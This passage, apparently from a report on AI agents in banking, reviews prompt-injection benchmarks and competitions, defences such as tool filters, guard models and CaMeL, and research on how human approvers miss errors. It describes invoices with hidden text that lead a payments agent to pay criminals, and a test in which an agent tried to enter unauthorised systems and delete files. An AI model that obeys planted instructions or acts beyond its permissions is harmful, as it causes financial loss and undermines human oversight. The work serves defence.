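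JPMorgan Chase also says that many of these practices are new and that firms don't yet apply them uniformly. When a bank buys an agent from a vendor, some controls depend on what the vendor can do and is willing to disclose. The bank in the example can't install a checkpoint inside the vendor's software or see how the vendor isolates one customer's agent from another's. But it owns the payment system, so it can use that system to enforce the limits, run the check against supplier records and reject the agent's credential.

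## Experiments on agents exposed to hostile instructions

In the cleaning-company example, the bank was exposed because the model followed instructions hidden in an invoice. Researchers measure how often models do this by giving an agent a task, planting hostile instructions in the material it reads, and checking whether it carries them out. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the model, the task and how many tries the attacker gets.

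### AgentDojo and its mock bank

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that researchers still use. The test gives an agent access to working imitations of an office suite, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. The bank has 11 tools, for jobs such as making transfers and summarising statements. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. In one attack, a criminal tries to make the agent send as much money as possible to another account. These examples closely resemble the payments agent's job, but they don't include purchase orders.

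The test pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The mock bank has 16 tasks and nine goals, which make 144 of the 629 cases. After each run, a fixed program checks whether money moved in the mock bank. Some earlier tests used a language model to simulate the tools and score the result, but hidden text that fools the agent might also fool that model.

AgentDojo also measures how many tasks the agent completes, both with and without attacks. Otherwise, an agent that stopped at every unusual invoice would get a perfect security score despite making no payments.

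Even with no attack, each of the ten models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, but in about 48% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team used for its detailed experiments. In the chat setting, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. Telling the attacker the names of the user and the model raised the overall success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, so a bank probably gains little by keeping its choice of model secret.

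More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weak models often followed the hidden text but then failed at the attacker's task. Some of the low attack success rates therefore reflected a lack of ability. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which describes AgentDojo as having more than 900 combinations of task and attack, explains how to check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and seeing whether it can complete it. Models have improved so much since 2024 that banks should not expect a hijacked agent to fail for lack of skill.

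### A public competition with cash prizes

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a competition held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people devised their own attacks on AI agents for a share of $171,800. AgentDojo, by contrast, used attacks written by its designers. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it along with several AI laboratories. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, each with rules the agent was supposed to follow. AI judges scored the attempts, and government experts heard appeals.

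Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, or roughly one in 29, led to a broken rule. The success rate was 12.7% when counted by user session instead of by attempt. Anyone comparing a vendor's attack rate with a published one needs to know the denominator of each.

The route of the attack made a large difference.

| Kind of violation | Attacker talks to the agent | Attacker plants text in what the agent reads |
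|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a harmful objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text was almost nine times as successful as conversation at getting an agent to take a prohibited action. The payments agent is exposed mainly to planted text, since suppliers send it documents and don't chat with it. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests having staff try to coerce an agent into acting outside its limits. Staff testing the payments agent should try this through invoices and emails as well as through chat, or the test could make the agent look much safer than it is.

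The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one query, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. With ten queries, the rate approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the figures overstate what an average attacker would achieve. They are still relevant to a bank, because criminals also reuse attacks that work, and someone who can send an invoice every week can make ten attempts in ten weeks.

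Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same provider shared weaknesses, so a bank that uses a second model to check the first should be wary of getting both from the same provider. Robustness had little consistent relation to a model's size or capability, which is a reason not to simply wait for a better model. All 22 models are old by late-2026 standards, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

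### Tests built around financial work

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on financial tasks that general tests leave out, such as applying credit rules and handling insurance claims. It has 31 simulated workplaces, based on real regulatory cases, in lending, insurance, securities, payments, money-laundering checks and risk management. Each has permission checks, an audit log and a database that the agent can change. The workplaces contain 107 weaknesses, such as a way to get a fraudulent approval, and the team wrote eight attacks on each weakness, for a total of 856. The test also includes 107 legitimate requests to catch defences that block too much. An attack succeeds only if it causes an observable change in the system, so alarming text alone doesn't count.

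The table shows six of the ten models. The last column shows the share of the 107 weaknesses that at least one of the eight attacks exploited.

| Model | All attacks | Payment and settlement attacks | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 53.3% |
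| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

The choice of model matters, since an attack on the worst model in the table was about seven times as likely to succeed as one on the best. But the ranking varies with the type of work. Attacks on the Gemini model succeeded 11.6% of the time in insurance and 31.2% in payments, while attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often in insurance than in payments. An insurer or a payments company that relies on the average could therefore pick the wrong model. These models predate the ones a bank can buy at the end of 2026, so a bank would need to rerun the test on the version it plans to use.

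The last column is probably closest to what a criminal cares about, since one working attack is enough. If each attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had an independent 6.7% chance of success, eight attacks would exploit about 43% of the weaknesses, but they exploited only 26%. Failures therefore cluster in particular workflows, and a firm that finds those workflows can put a hard limit on them without slowing everything else.

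FinVault, however, only partly reflects the attacks the payments agent faces. Only 214 of its 856 attacks count as prompt injection. Half try to persuade the model to break its rules, and the remaining quarter rely on false authority or emotional pressure. A customer-service agent faces these other attacks every day, but they are somewhat less relevant to an agent that reads invoices.

*FraudBench* (2026) comes closer to customer service by putting an agent in a mock bank with a large body of policy, several classes of fraud and long conversations. Whether a request is safe can depend on what happened earlier, which a test that scores each message separately would miss. For example, sending a replacement card to a customer's address is routine, unless someone changed the address an hour earlier after failing an identity check.

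Researchers also use FinVault to test defences, but the small number of cases limits how precisely they can measure the results. *FinHarness* (2026) compares safety layers around the same agent, built on the small model GPT-4o mini, using 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, each run once. Keeping the agent the same is good design because any difference in the results then comes from the safety layer. But if a layer let five of the 107 attacks through, the 4.7% rate would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 10.5%.

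The false-alarm rate is even harder to estimate. A layer that wrongly blocked none of the 107 legitimate cases could still have an actual false-alarm rate of almost 3%. At 10,000 payments a month, that would hold up nearly 300 legitimate payments.

### Restricting tools to the task

In section 2, the bank fixed the agent's permissions in advance. Researchers have also tested permissions that change with each task. AgentDojo includes a simple version called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model reads the user's request and picks the tools it will need. The software withholds all the others until the task is done. If a user asks for a summary of the day's email, the agent gets the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it, so hidden text in a message can't make it send anything.

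Debenedetti and colleagues found that filtering the agent's tools cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter works so well largely because many of the test's user tasks only involve reading information, while the attacks need to change something. It can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases.

The filter can't help in 17% of the 629 cases, or about 107, and attacks still succeeded in 7.5%, or about 47. If all the remaining successes fell among those 107 cases, the attack rate within that group would be about 44%, close to the 48% for GPT-4o with no defence. The published figures don't show where the successes fell, so this is only a guess, but it is what one would expect if the filter protected some tasks almost completely and the rest not at all. This should worry anyone automating payments, because paying an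 invoice requires the payment tool, so the payments agent would be in the unprotected group most of the time.

The filter also requires the agent to choose its tools in advance. An agent that finds an unusually high invoice may need to search the mailbox for a manager's approval, but it can't identify that need until it has read the invoice. The bank could let the agent add tools as it works, but hidden text could then influence which ones it adds.

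Another approach leaves the tools available and inspects each use. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard, a separate model trained to spot unsafe steps, just before the agent uses a tool. The tests cover AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. Those instructions make the test much more realistic. For example, an agent paying an invoice should follow its instruction to quote reference 4471. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would do well on simple attack tests, but suppliers couldn't match its payments to their accounts.

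A guard is itself a model, so it can miss attacks or raise false alarms. In AgentDojo, a detector that scanned what the tools returned cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Yang and colleagues found a severe trade-off of the same kind when they tested guard models on financial work. Their results don't rule out a better guard, but a bank should ask for a guard's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate.

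### CaMeL, a defence by design

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tries to protect an agent without having to recognise an attack. It splits the agent into parts so that the part that decides what to do never reads untrusted material. For example, if a clerk asks the agent to pay this week's invoice from the cleaning company, that part reads the clerk's request but not the invoice.

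1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, then call the payment tool with those values.
2. A separate reading model opens the invoice and returns the values in a fixed format. It has no tools, so hidden text can't make it pay anyone.
3. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It attaches a label to each value recording where the value came from and who may see it, and carries the labels along when the program combines values.
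4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with written rules. A rule might require the destination account to come from the supplier records. If the account came from an email, the software refuses the payment or asks a person.

This addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem fairly directly. The payment request now carries a record of whose information influenced it, and a rule can treat the supplier's information differently from the clerk's.

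On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantee comes from the structure of the software, so it doesn't depend on the model resisting a particular set of attacks. Hidden text can't add a step to the program or send a labelled value anywhere the rules forbid. If the payments agent's completion rate also fell by seven percentage points, clerks would have 700 more invoices to handle each month, or 35 hours of work at three minutes each. Invoices are more uniform than AgentDojo's tasks, so the actual drop might be smaller.

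The guarantee is limited because the reading model can still return false information. If the hidden text makes it report the wrong amount for an invoice, the program runs as planned and pays that amount. AgentDojo pointed out in 2024 that isolating the planner would leave this gap, because an attack that only alters the result of one step does not need to hijack the rest. Ordinary invoice fraud, with false bank details in plain view, gets through for the same reason unless a rule about accounts catches it.

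Somebody also has to write those rules. CaMeL would have paid the $8,400 to the criminal unless a rule restricted where the account number could come from, for example by allowing only accounts in the supplier records. Removing the account field from the agent's payment form, the simpler measure from section 2, would also have stopped the payment. For a narrow job like paying invoices, a bank may get most of the benefit that way. CaMeL seems more useful for an agent with varied work, where nobody can design a form for every action.

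This design also gives up some of the flexibility that firms buy agents for. The planning model never sees the email, so it can't change its plan in response to what the email says. A request such as "do whatever the supplier asks" can't be turned into a safe program. And if the rules send too many cases to a person, that person may start approving them without checking.

| Defence | What it restricts | Result on AgentDojo | What remains open for the payments agent |
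|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detector | Stops the agent when returned text looks hostile | Attacks fell to about 8% | Missed attacks, and many false alarms |
| Tool filter | Withholds tools that the task doesn't need | Attacks fell to 7.5% | The task needs the payment tool |
| CaMeL | Fixes the steps in advance and checks where each value came from | 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% undefended | False information in a field that the rules allow |

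These results aren't enough to rank the defences. The detector and the filter were tested against fixed attacks on a 2024 model, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker is a greater threat to the detector than to the filter, because the detector has to recognise hostile text, which the filter doesn't need to do once it has chosen the tools.

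Banks and insurers have proposed a simpler version of CaMeL's last step. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper from the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), an industry group, describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that an attacker manipulates into sending a large transfer through its refund tool. It proposes a fixed rule that blocks any refund that changes the beneficiary's account or exceeds an approved amount. The paper came out of workshops and contains no experiments. But because the rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement, a bank can test it exhaustively, which isn't possible with a model.

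### From an attack rate to a loss

A bank that wants to know what all this would cost needs four quantities. The expected monthly loss is roughly

$$N \times p \times m \times L$$

where $N$ is the number of hostile invoices that reach the agent, $p$ is the chance that the agent obeys one, $m$ is the chance that every later control then misses the payment, and $L$ is the average amount lost. The experiments estimate only $p$.

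Suppose five hostile invoices arrive each month, a clerk catches nine in ten of the resulting payments by phoning the supplier, and each payment that gets through costs $8,400. Using FinVault's payment figures, the expected monthly loss is about $260 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about $1,700 with Qwen3-Max. If 500 hostile invoices arrive, the loss with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises to about $26,000. The number of attacks can therefore matter more than the choice of model, and no laboratory test can measure how many a firm will face. EFR concedes that the likelihood and impact of these risks are hard to assess while the technology is so new.

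The attack rate may not apply to real attacks on banks either. Participants in the 2025 competition saw at once whether an attempt had worked and could try again without penalty. A criminal who emails a bank sees only whether the money arrives, and may lose the use of a hijacked mailbox after one failure. This makes the criminal's job harder. But the criminal may have months to prepare and may gain far more than a competition prize.

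Most of these tests also leave out a real firm's controls around the agent, such as the clerk, the daily cap and the phone call. A transfer that counts as a successful attack in AgentDojo might be held for review and rejected at a well-run bank. The formula multiplies $p$ by $m$, which assumes that a deceived agent has no effect on the clerk. This is optimistic when the clerk relies on the agent's own summary of the invoice.

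### The life insurer's test

The life insurer's test from section 1 took place inside a financial firm. The models' own resistance failed there, as the rates above would suggest. Testers got agents to try to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

DIGIT reports that the agent attempted these actions, but not whether it succeeded or which controls worked. The insurer's permissions may have blocked the deletion, in which case the live system would probably block it too. The agent may have been running in a test environment with nothing valuable in it, in which case the result gives no assurance about the live system. Or a tester may have stepped in, but no tester would be there to do that at 3 a.m.

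A firm running its own test can settle this by recording what the agent tried to do on each attempt and what stopped it. The FSB's June draft similarly calls for adversarial testing to cover the effectiveness of the controls as well as the model's vulnerability. The firm can also test the controls without the model. A tester logs in to a test copy of the live system, using a credential with the agent's exact permissions, and tries to delete a file, edit a supplier's bank details and release a payment above the limit. The system should refuse every attempt. This test takes an afternoon, and its results remain valid when the vendor changes the model, as long as the permissions stay the same.

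## Experiments on people who check the work of machines

The loss estimate in section 3 is based on the assumption that a clerk catches nine in ten of the bad payments that reach the approval gate. Psychologists have measured catch rates for people looking for tumours, weapons and software faults, and nine in ten is close to the best they have found. Catch rates fall when errors are rare or when a machine has already suggested an answer, and both conditions apply to a clerk who approves an agent's payments.

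### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the results.

Trained professionals show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. None reported noticing a planted case. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to someone expecting them. The two settings differed in more than rarity, but the radiologists should have been more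 motivated in the clinic, where they believed they were reading real patients' scans.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches to study even rarer targets. The figures in the last row come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Who searched | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
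|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in a simulated baggage check | 7% (half of cases had a target) | 30% (1% of cases) |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 12% (half of cases) | 30% (about 1% of cases) |
| Players of a baggage-screening game | 8% (items that appeared more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time) |

At the 99.9% accuracy assumed in section 1, one in 1,000 of the payments agent's proposals is wrong, and the players missed almost three in four targets when targets were about that rare. A clerk should do better, because comparing an account number with a record is easier than spotting a weapon in a cluttered image. The bank can also make bad payments less rare in the clerk's queue. Suppose two payments a month go to criminals, both to new accounts. If the clerk reviews all 10,000 payments, one in 5,000 is bad, but if the clerk reviews only the 100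 payments to new or changed accounts, one in 50 is. The narrower gate from section 2 therefore saves time and probably improves the checking.

A better model has the opposite effect on the clerk, who sees bad payments less often and may miss a larger share of them. With five hostile invoices a month, FinVault's attack rates imply about two bad payments a month from an agent built on Qwen3-Max, but only one every three months from an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If seeing so few raised the clerk's miss rate from 10% to 30%, the expected monthly loss with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be about $780 instead of $260. That is still well below the $1,700 for Qwen3-Max, but the bank would lose about a third of the savings from using the better model.

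*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. Searchers remain about as able to tell a target from a harmless item, but they want more evidence before they report one. This threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though the true figure is probably lower because smaller studies found larger shifts. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. A payments clerk who has seen only genuine account changes for months may likewise want a stronger reason before phoning a supplier to check one. The clerk's threshold matters much less if the bank requires a call for every changed account.

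Some misses may have simpler causes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). People who keep giving the same response can also start giving it too quickly (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). For these hasty responses, giving the clerk a few minutes to recall an approved payment might help more than training.

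### Automation bias

The clerk also sees a payment that the agent has already proposed, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring, covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a clerk might approve a changed account because the runtime check raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong suggestion, such as the agent's proposal to pay the $8,400.

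A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

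The payments agent would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so people become less able to catch the remaining failures. It also describes experiments in which people opened the information that would have exposed an error and still missed the error. A log showing that a clerk opened the invoice therefore doesn't prove that the clerk checked it.

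Expertise may give some protection. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. When experts did familiar work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. But Dratsch's radiologists showed bias under those same conditions, so a bank shouldn't count on expertise to prevent it.

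The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen can easily make rejecting a payment harder than approving it, for example by requiring a form to reject it but only one click to release it. A bank could ask for a short reason for either decision.

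Researchers have tested remedies for automation bias mainly in aviation and medicine. *Check the box!*, which extends the work to hiring, summarises several flight-simulator experiments. Pilots showed less bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Crews were as prone to it as individuals, which should worry a bank that relies on dual approval. People did better after researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by contrast, reports little success so far from training, prompts to verify or exposure to the machine's failures.

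### Repeated warnings

Habituation is a decline in attention to something a person sees often. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Brain scans also show that activity in visual areas falls when people see a warning for the second time. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression, and *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* links it to "warning fatigue" among computer users.

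If the bank's software flagged every new or changed account, a clerk would see about five such alerts a day. If the clerk's attention declined at the rate seen in that experiment, most of it could be gone by the end of the first day.

Warnings can still have some effect in payments. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports laboratory experiments in which anti-fraud warnings made people take longer over mobile payments. The delay was greatest when the risk was medium and smaller when it was high, when a bank would most want people to stop. Taking longer also doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. It seems wiser to use a hard block for payments that nobody should release, and to save warnings for cases where the clerk has something to investigate.

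### People supervising agents

Researchers have begun to test these problems together in experiments with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that passed the automatic checks. Although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five.

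Most of them had tried to check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage the participant reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed the fault | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more faults by other routes.)

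The biggest drop came from checks that could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A payments clerk can easily make the same mistake by comparing the agent's draft with the cleaning company's invoice, since both contain the criminal's account number. The clerk has to compare the draft with the supplier record or phone the supplier.

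Some developers take similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although each of these groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a bank should staff its approval gate with people who know payments well, even if they have never used an agent.

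Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the fault, so the gap doesn't prove that more time would have helped them catch the faults they missed.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the real decline could be much smaller. On a payments desk, hundreds of good payments may separate two bad ones, so the extra care could fade before the next bad one arrives.

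Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to help reviewers by improving the display. They ran three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps. With the original display, people working with the agent answered a question about the savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two.

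The team's final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations) but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy (0.18). When people missed an error, it also raised their confidence in the agent's answer (by 0.85). These are rough estimates from only 12 people, but the combination is worrying because a bank that asked its clerks whether they liked such a screen might wrongly conclude that it had made human approval safer.

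People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. An approval screen should therefore give less space to the agent's account of its steps and more to evidence from the bank's own records, such as the account number on file. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly found, in two studies of people judging AI output, that it is hard to help people once they have seen an answer from a system that is usually right. The bank could have the clerk look up the supplier's account before the screen shows the agent's proposal.

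### What improves detection

Some of the better evidence is for planted test cases. Many countries require airports to project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the software tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students searching for letters on a screen. In an experiment with 32 students, planted targets with feedback raised the detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, which cut misses by about a quarter. False alarms did not rise measurably.

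The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In an experiment with 160 students, planting one letter in the test cases didn't help them detect another letter that never appeared there. A bank that plants only invoices with changed accounts therefore shouldn't expect its clerks to get better at spotting duplicate invoices.

Other results are less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but it also produced more false alarms. Neither having two people search together nor forcing people to respond more slowly helped. Becker and colleagues describe the wider evidence on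 second readers as mixed. A compulsory 30-second wait before the clerk can press "approve" is easy to add, but the clerk may well not use the time to check anything.

Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that searchers' thresholds shifted further when they learned the result after every case, perhaps because most results confirmed that nothing was wrong. Showing a clerk a confirmation after each good payment could likewise make the next bad one harder to catch. Feedback on a batch of work may be more useful. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that improvement.

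Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when finding those targets earned them more. A bank that judges its clerks by how quickly they clear the queue gives them the opposite incentive.

A bank could also test its own approval screens before relying on them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a good design. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions to approve or deny an agent's action, using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other organised them around the cumulative consequences of the agent's actions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the arrangement. For the payments agent, the bank could compare a plain list of payments with a running total for each account. The running total should make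 it easier to notice a payment that someone has split to stay below the threshold.

### From the laboratory to a payments desk

Payments clerks have some advantages over students searching for letters. They know the work, they answer for their mistakes, and much of their job is following a procedure rather than searching. A clerk who has to phone the supplier about every changed account doesn't need to notice anything odd first, as long as the clerk makes the call. Clerks also rarely get the immediate feedback that enlarges the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory, because fraud often comes to light only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

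But clerks also work under pressure that most of these experiments left out. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when they were in a hurry. At the $1,000 limit in section 1, two clerks would each have to check more than 140 payments a day. A criminal could also use hidden text to make the agent give the clerk false evidence, whereas nobody in the coding experiment was adapting the evidence to fool a particular reviewer.

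The radiologists in the 2013 study are probably the closest match, because they were professionals doing their normal job and looking for something rare and serious. They missed 30% of cancers. If a clerk missed 30% of bad payments, the expected loss would be three times the estimate in section 3. Until a bank has its own figure, 30% seems a safer assumption than 10%.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant known cases to measure performance, and a bank could do the same. If it plants five false invoices a month and the clerk catches 42 of the 60 in a year, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 80%. The rate for real fraud may be lower, because five planted cases among about 100 reviews make bad payments seem much more common than they are. The payment system must also block any test payment the clerk approves, without letting the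 clerk tell which payments are tests.

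## Usage records, supervisory reviews and surveys

Logs are the most reliable evidence on agents already in use, because they record what people did rather than what they remember or will admit. But the detailed public logs come from programmers rather than financial staff such as payments clerks. Supervisors have examined banks and insurers but have published few numbers. Surveys provide more numbers, but these mostly cover how many firms use AI and seldom what their agents can access.

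### What an approval rate can prove

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI laboratory Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Under its original default settings, it needed the user's approval before each command or change. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic interprets the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve requests reflexively.

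They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a user who examined every one and never made a mistake would also approve 97%. The share of proposals that a reviewer rejects is

$$r = bd + (1-b)f$$

where $b$ is the share of proposals that are bad, $d$ is the share of bad ones the reviewer rejects, and $f$ is the share of good ones the reviewer rejects by mistake. The log gives only $r$. Three very different reviewers could all reject 3%:

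| Reviewer | Bad proposals ($b$) | Bad ones rejected ($d$) | Good ones rejected ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything correctly | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks badly | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Rejects at random | Any share | 3% | 3% |

A low approval rate isn't reassuring either. One in 1,000 of the payments agent's proposals is wrong, so a perfect clerk would approve 99.9% of them. A clerk who approved 97% would reject 300 payments a month, and at least 290 of those would be correct. JPMorgan Chase's plan to look for rubber-stamping in approval patterns would have this problem if the bank looked only at the rate.

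To detect rubber-stamping, a bank needs to measure $d$ and $f$ separately, using cases where it already knows the right answer. A reviewer who isn't checking will reject bad proposals about as often as good ones. In a test of this kind by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97%. The time a clerk takes is easier to measure, but it can only show that a check didn't happen. A clerk who approves a payment in one second can't have phoned the supplier, but one who takes five minutes may not have phoned either.

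Claude Code also shows users plans for longer pieces of work, and Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of these. Some of those users probably preferred a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that people engage more with one substantial decision than with a long series of small ones. A bank could similarly ask a clerk to approve the day's payment run as a whole, with new accounts and large totals at the top. One false account among 480 payments is easy to overlook, so changed accounts would still need their own check.

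### Users who remove their own gate

Many Claude Code users have changed their settings to see fewer permission requests. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

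Rules that let an agent run commands without asking are often much broader than they look. To stop approval requests about a harmless script, a user might let the agent run any Python program. But a Python program can also delete files or send data, so the rule allows almost anything. Anthropic found that 5% allow every shell command outright and another 43% have rules that are essentially equivalent. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of users have an agent with almost no limits.

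A separate Anthropic study of millions of interactions, discussed in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, also found that automatic approval is more common among more experienced users. This could reflect justified trust, since someone who has watched an agent for months knows which jobs it does well, or it could reflect fatigue. It's also possible that people who distrust the agent stop using it, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group even if nobody changed their mind.

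A payments clerk should not be able to widen an automatic approval that reduces the clerk's own work. Someone else at the bank should hold that power, and each exception should have an expiry date. Otherwise, the approval step may end up stopping very little, even though it remains in the process diagram.

### Fewer requests through separation

Separating an agent's environment reduces the number of approvals without requiring anyone to trust the agent more. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, an environment with fixed boundaries within which the agent can work freely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use.

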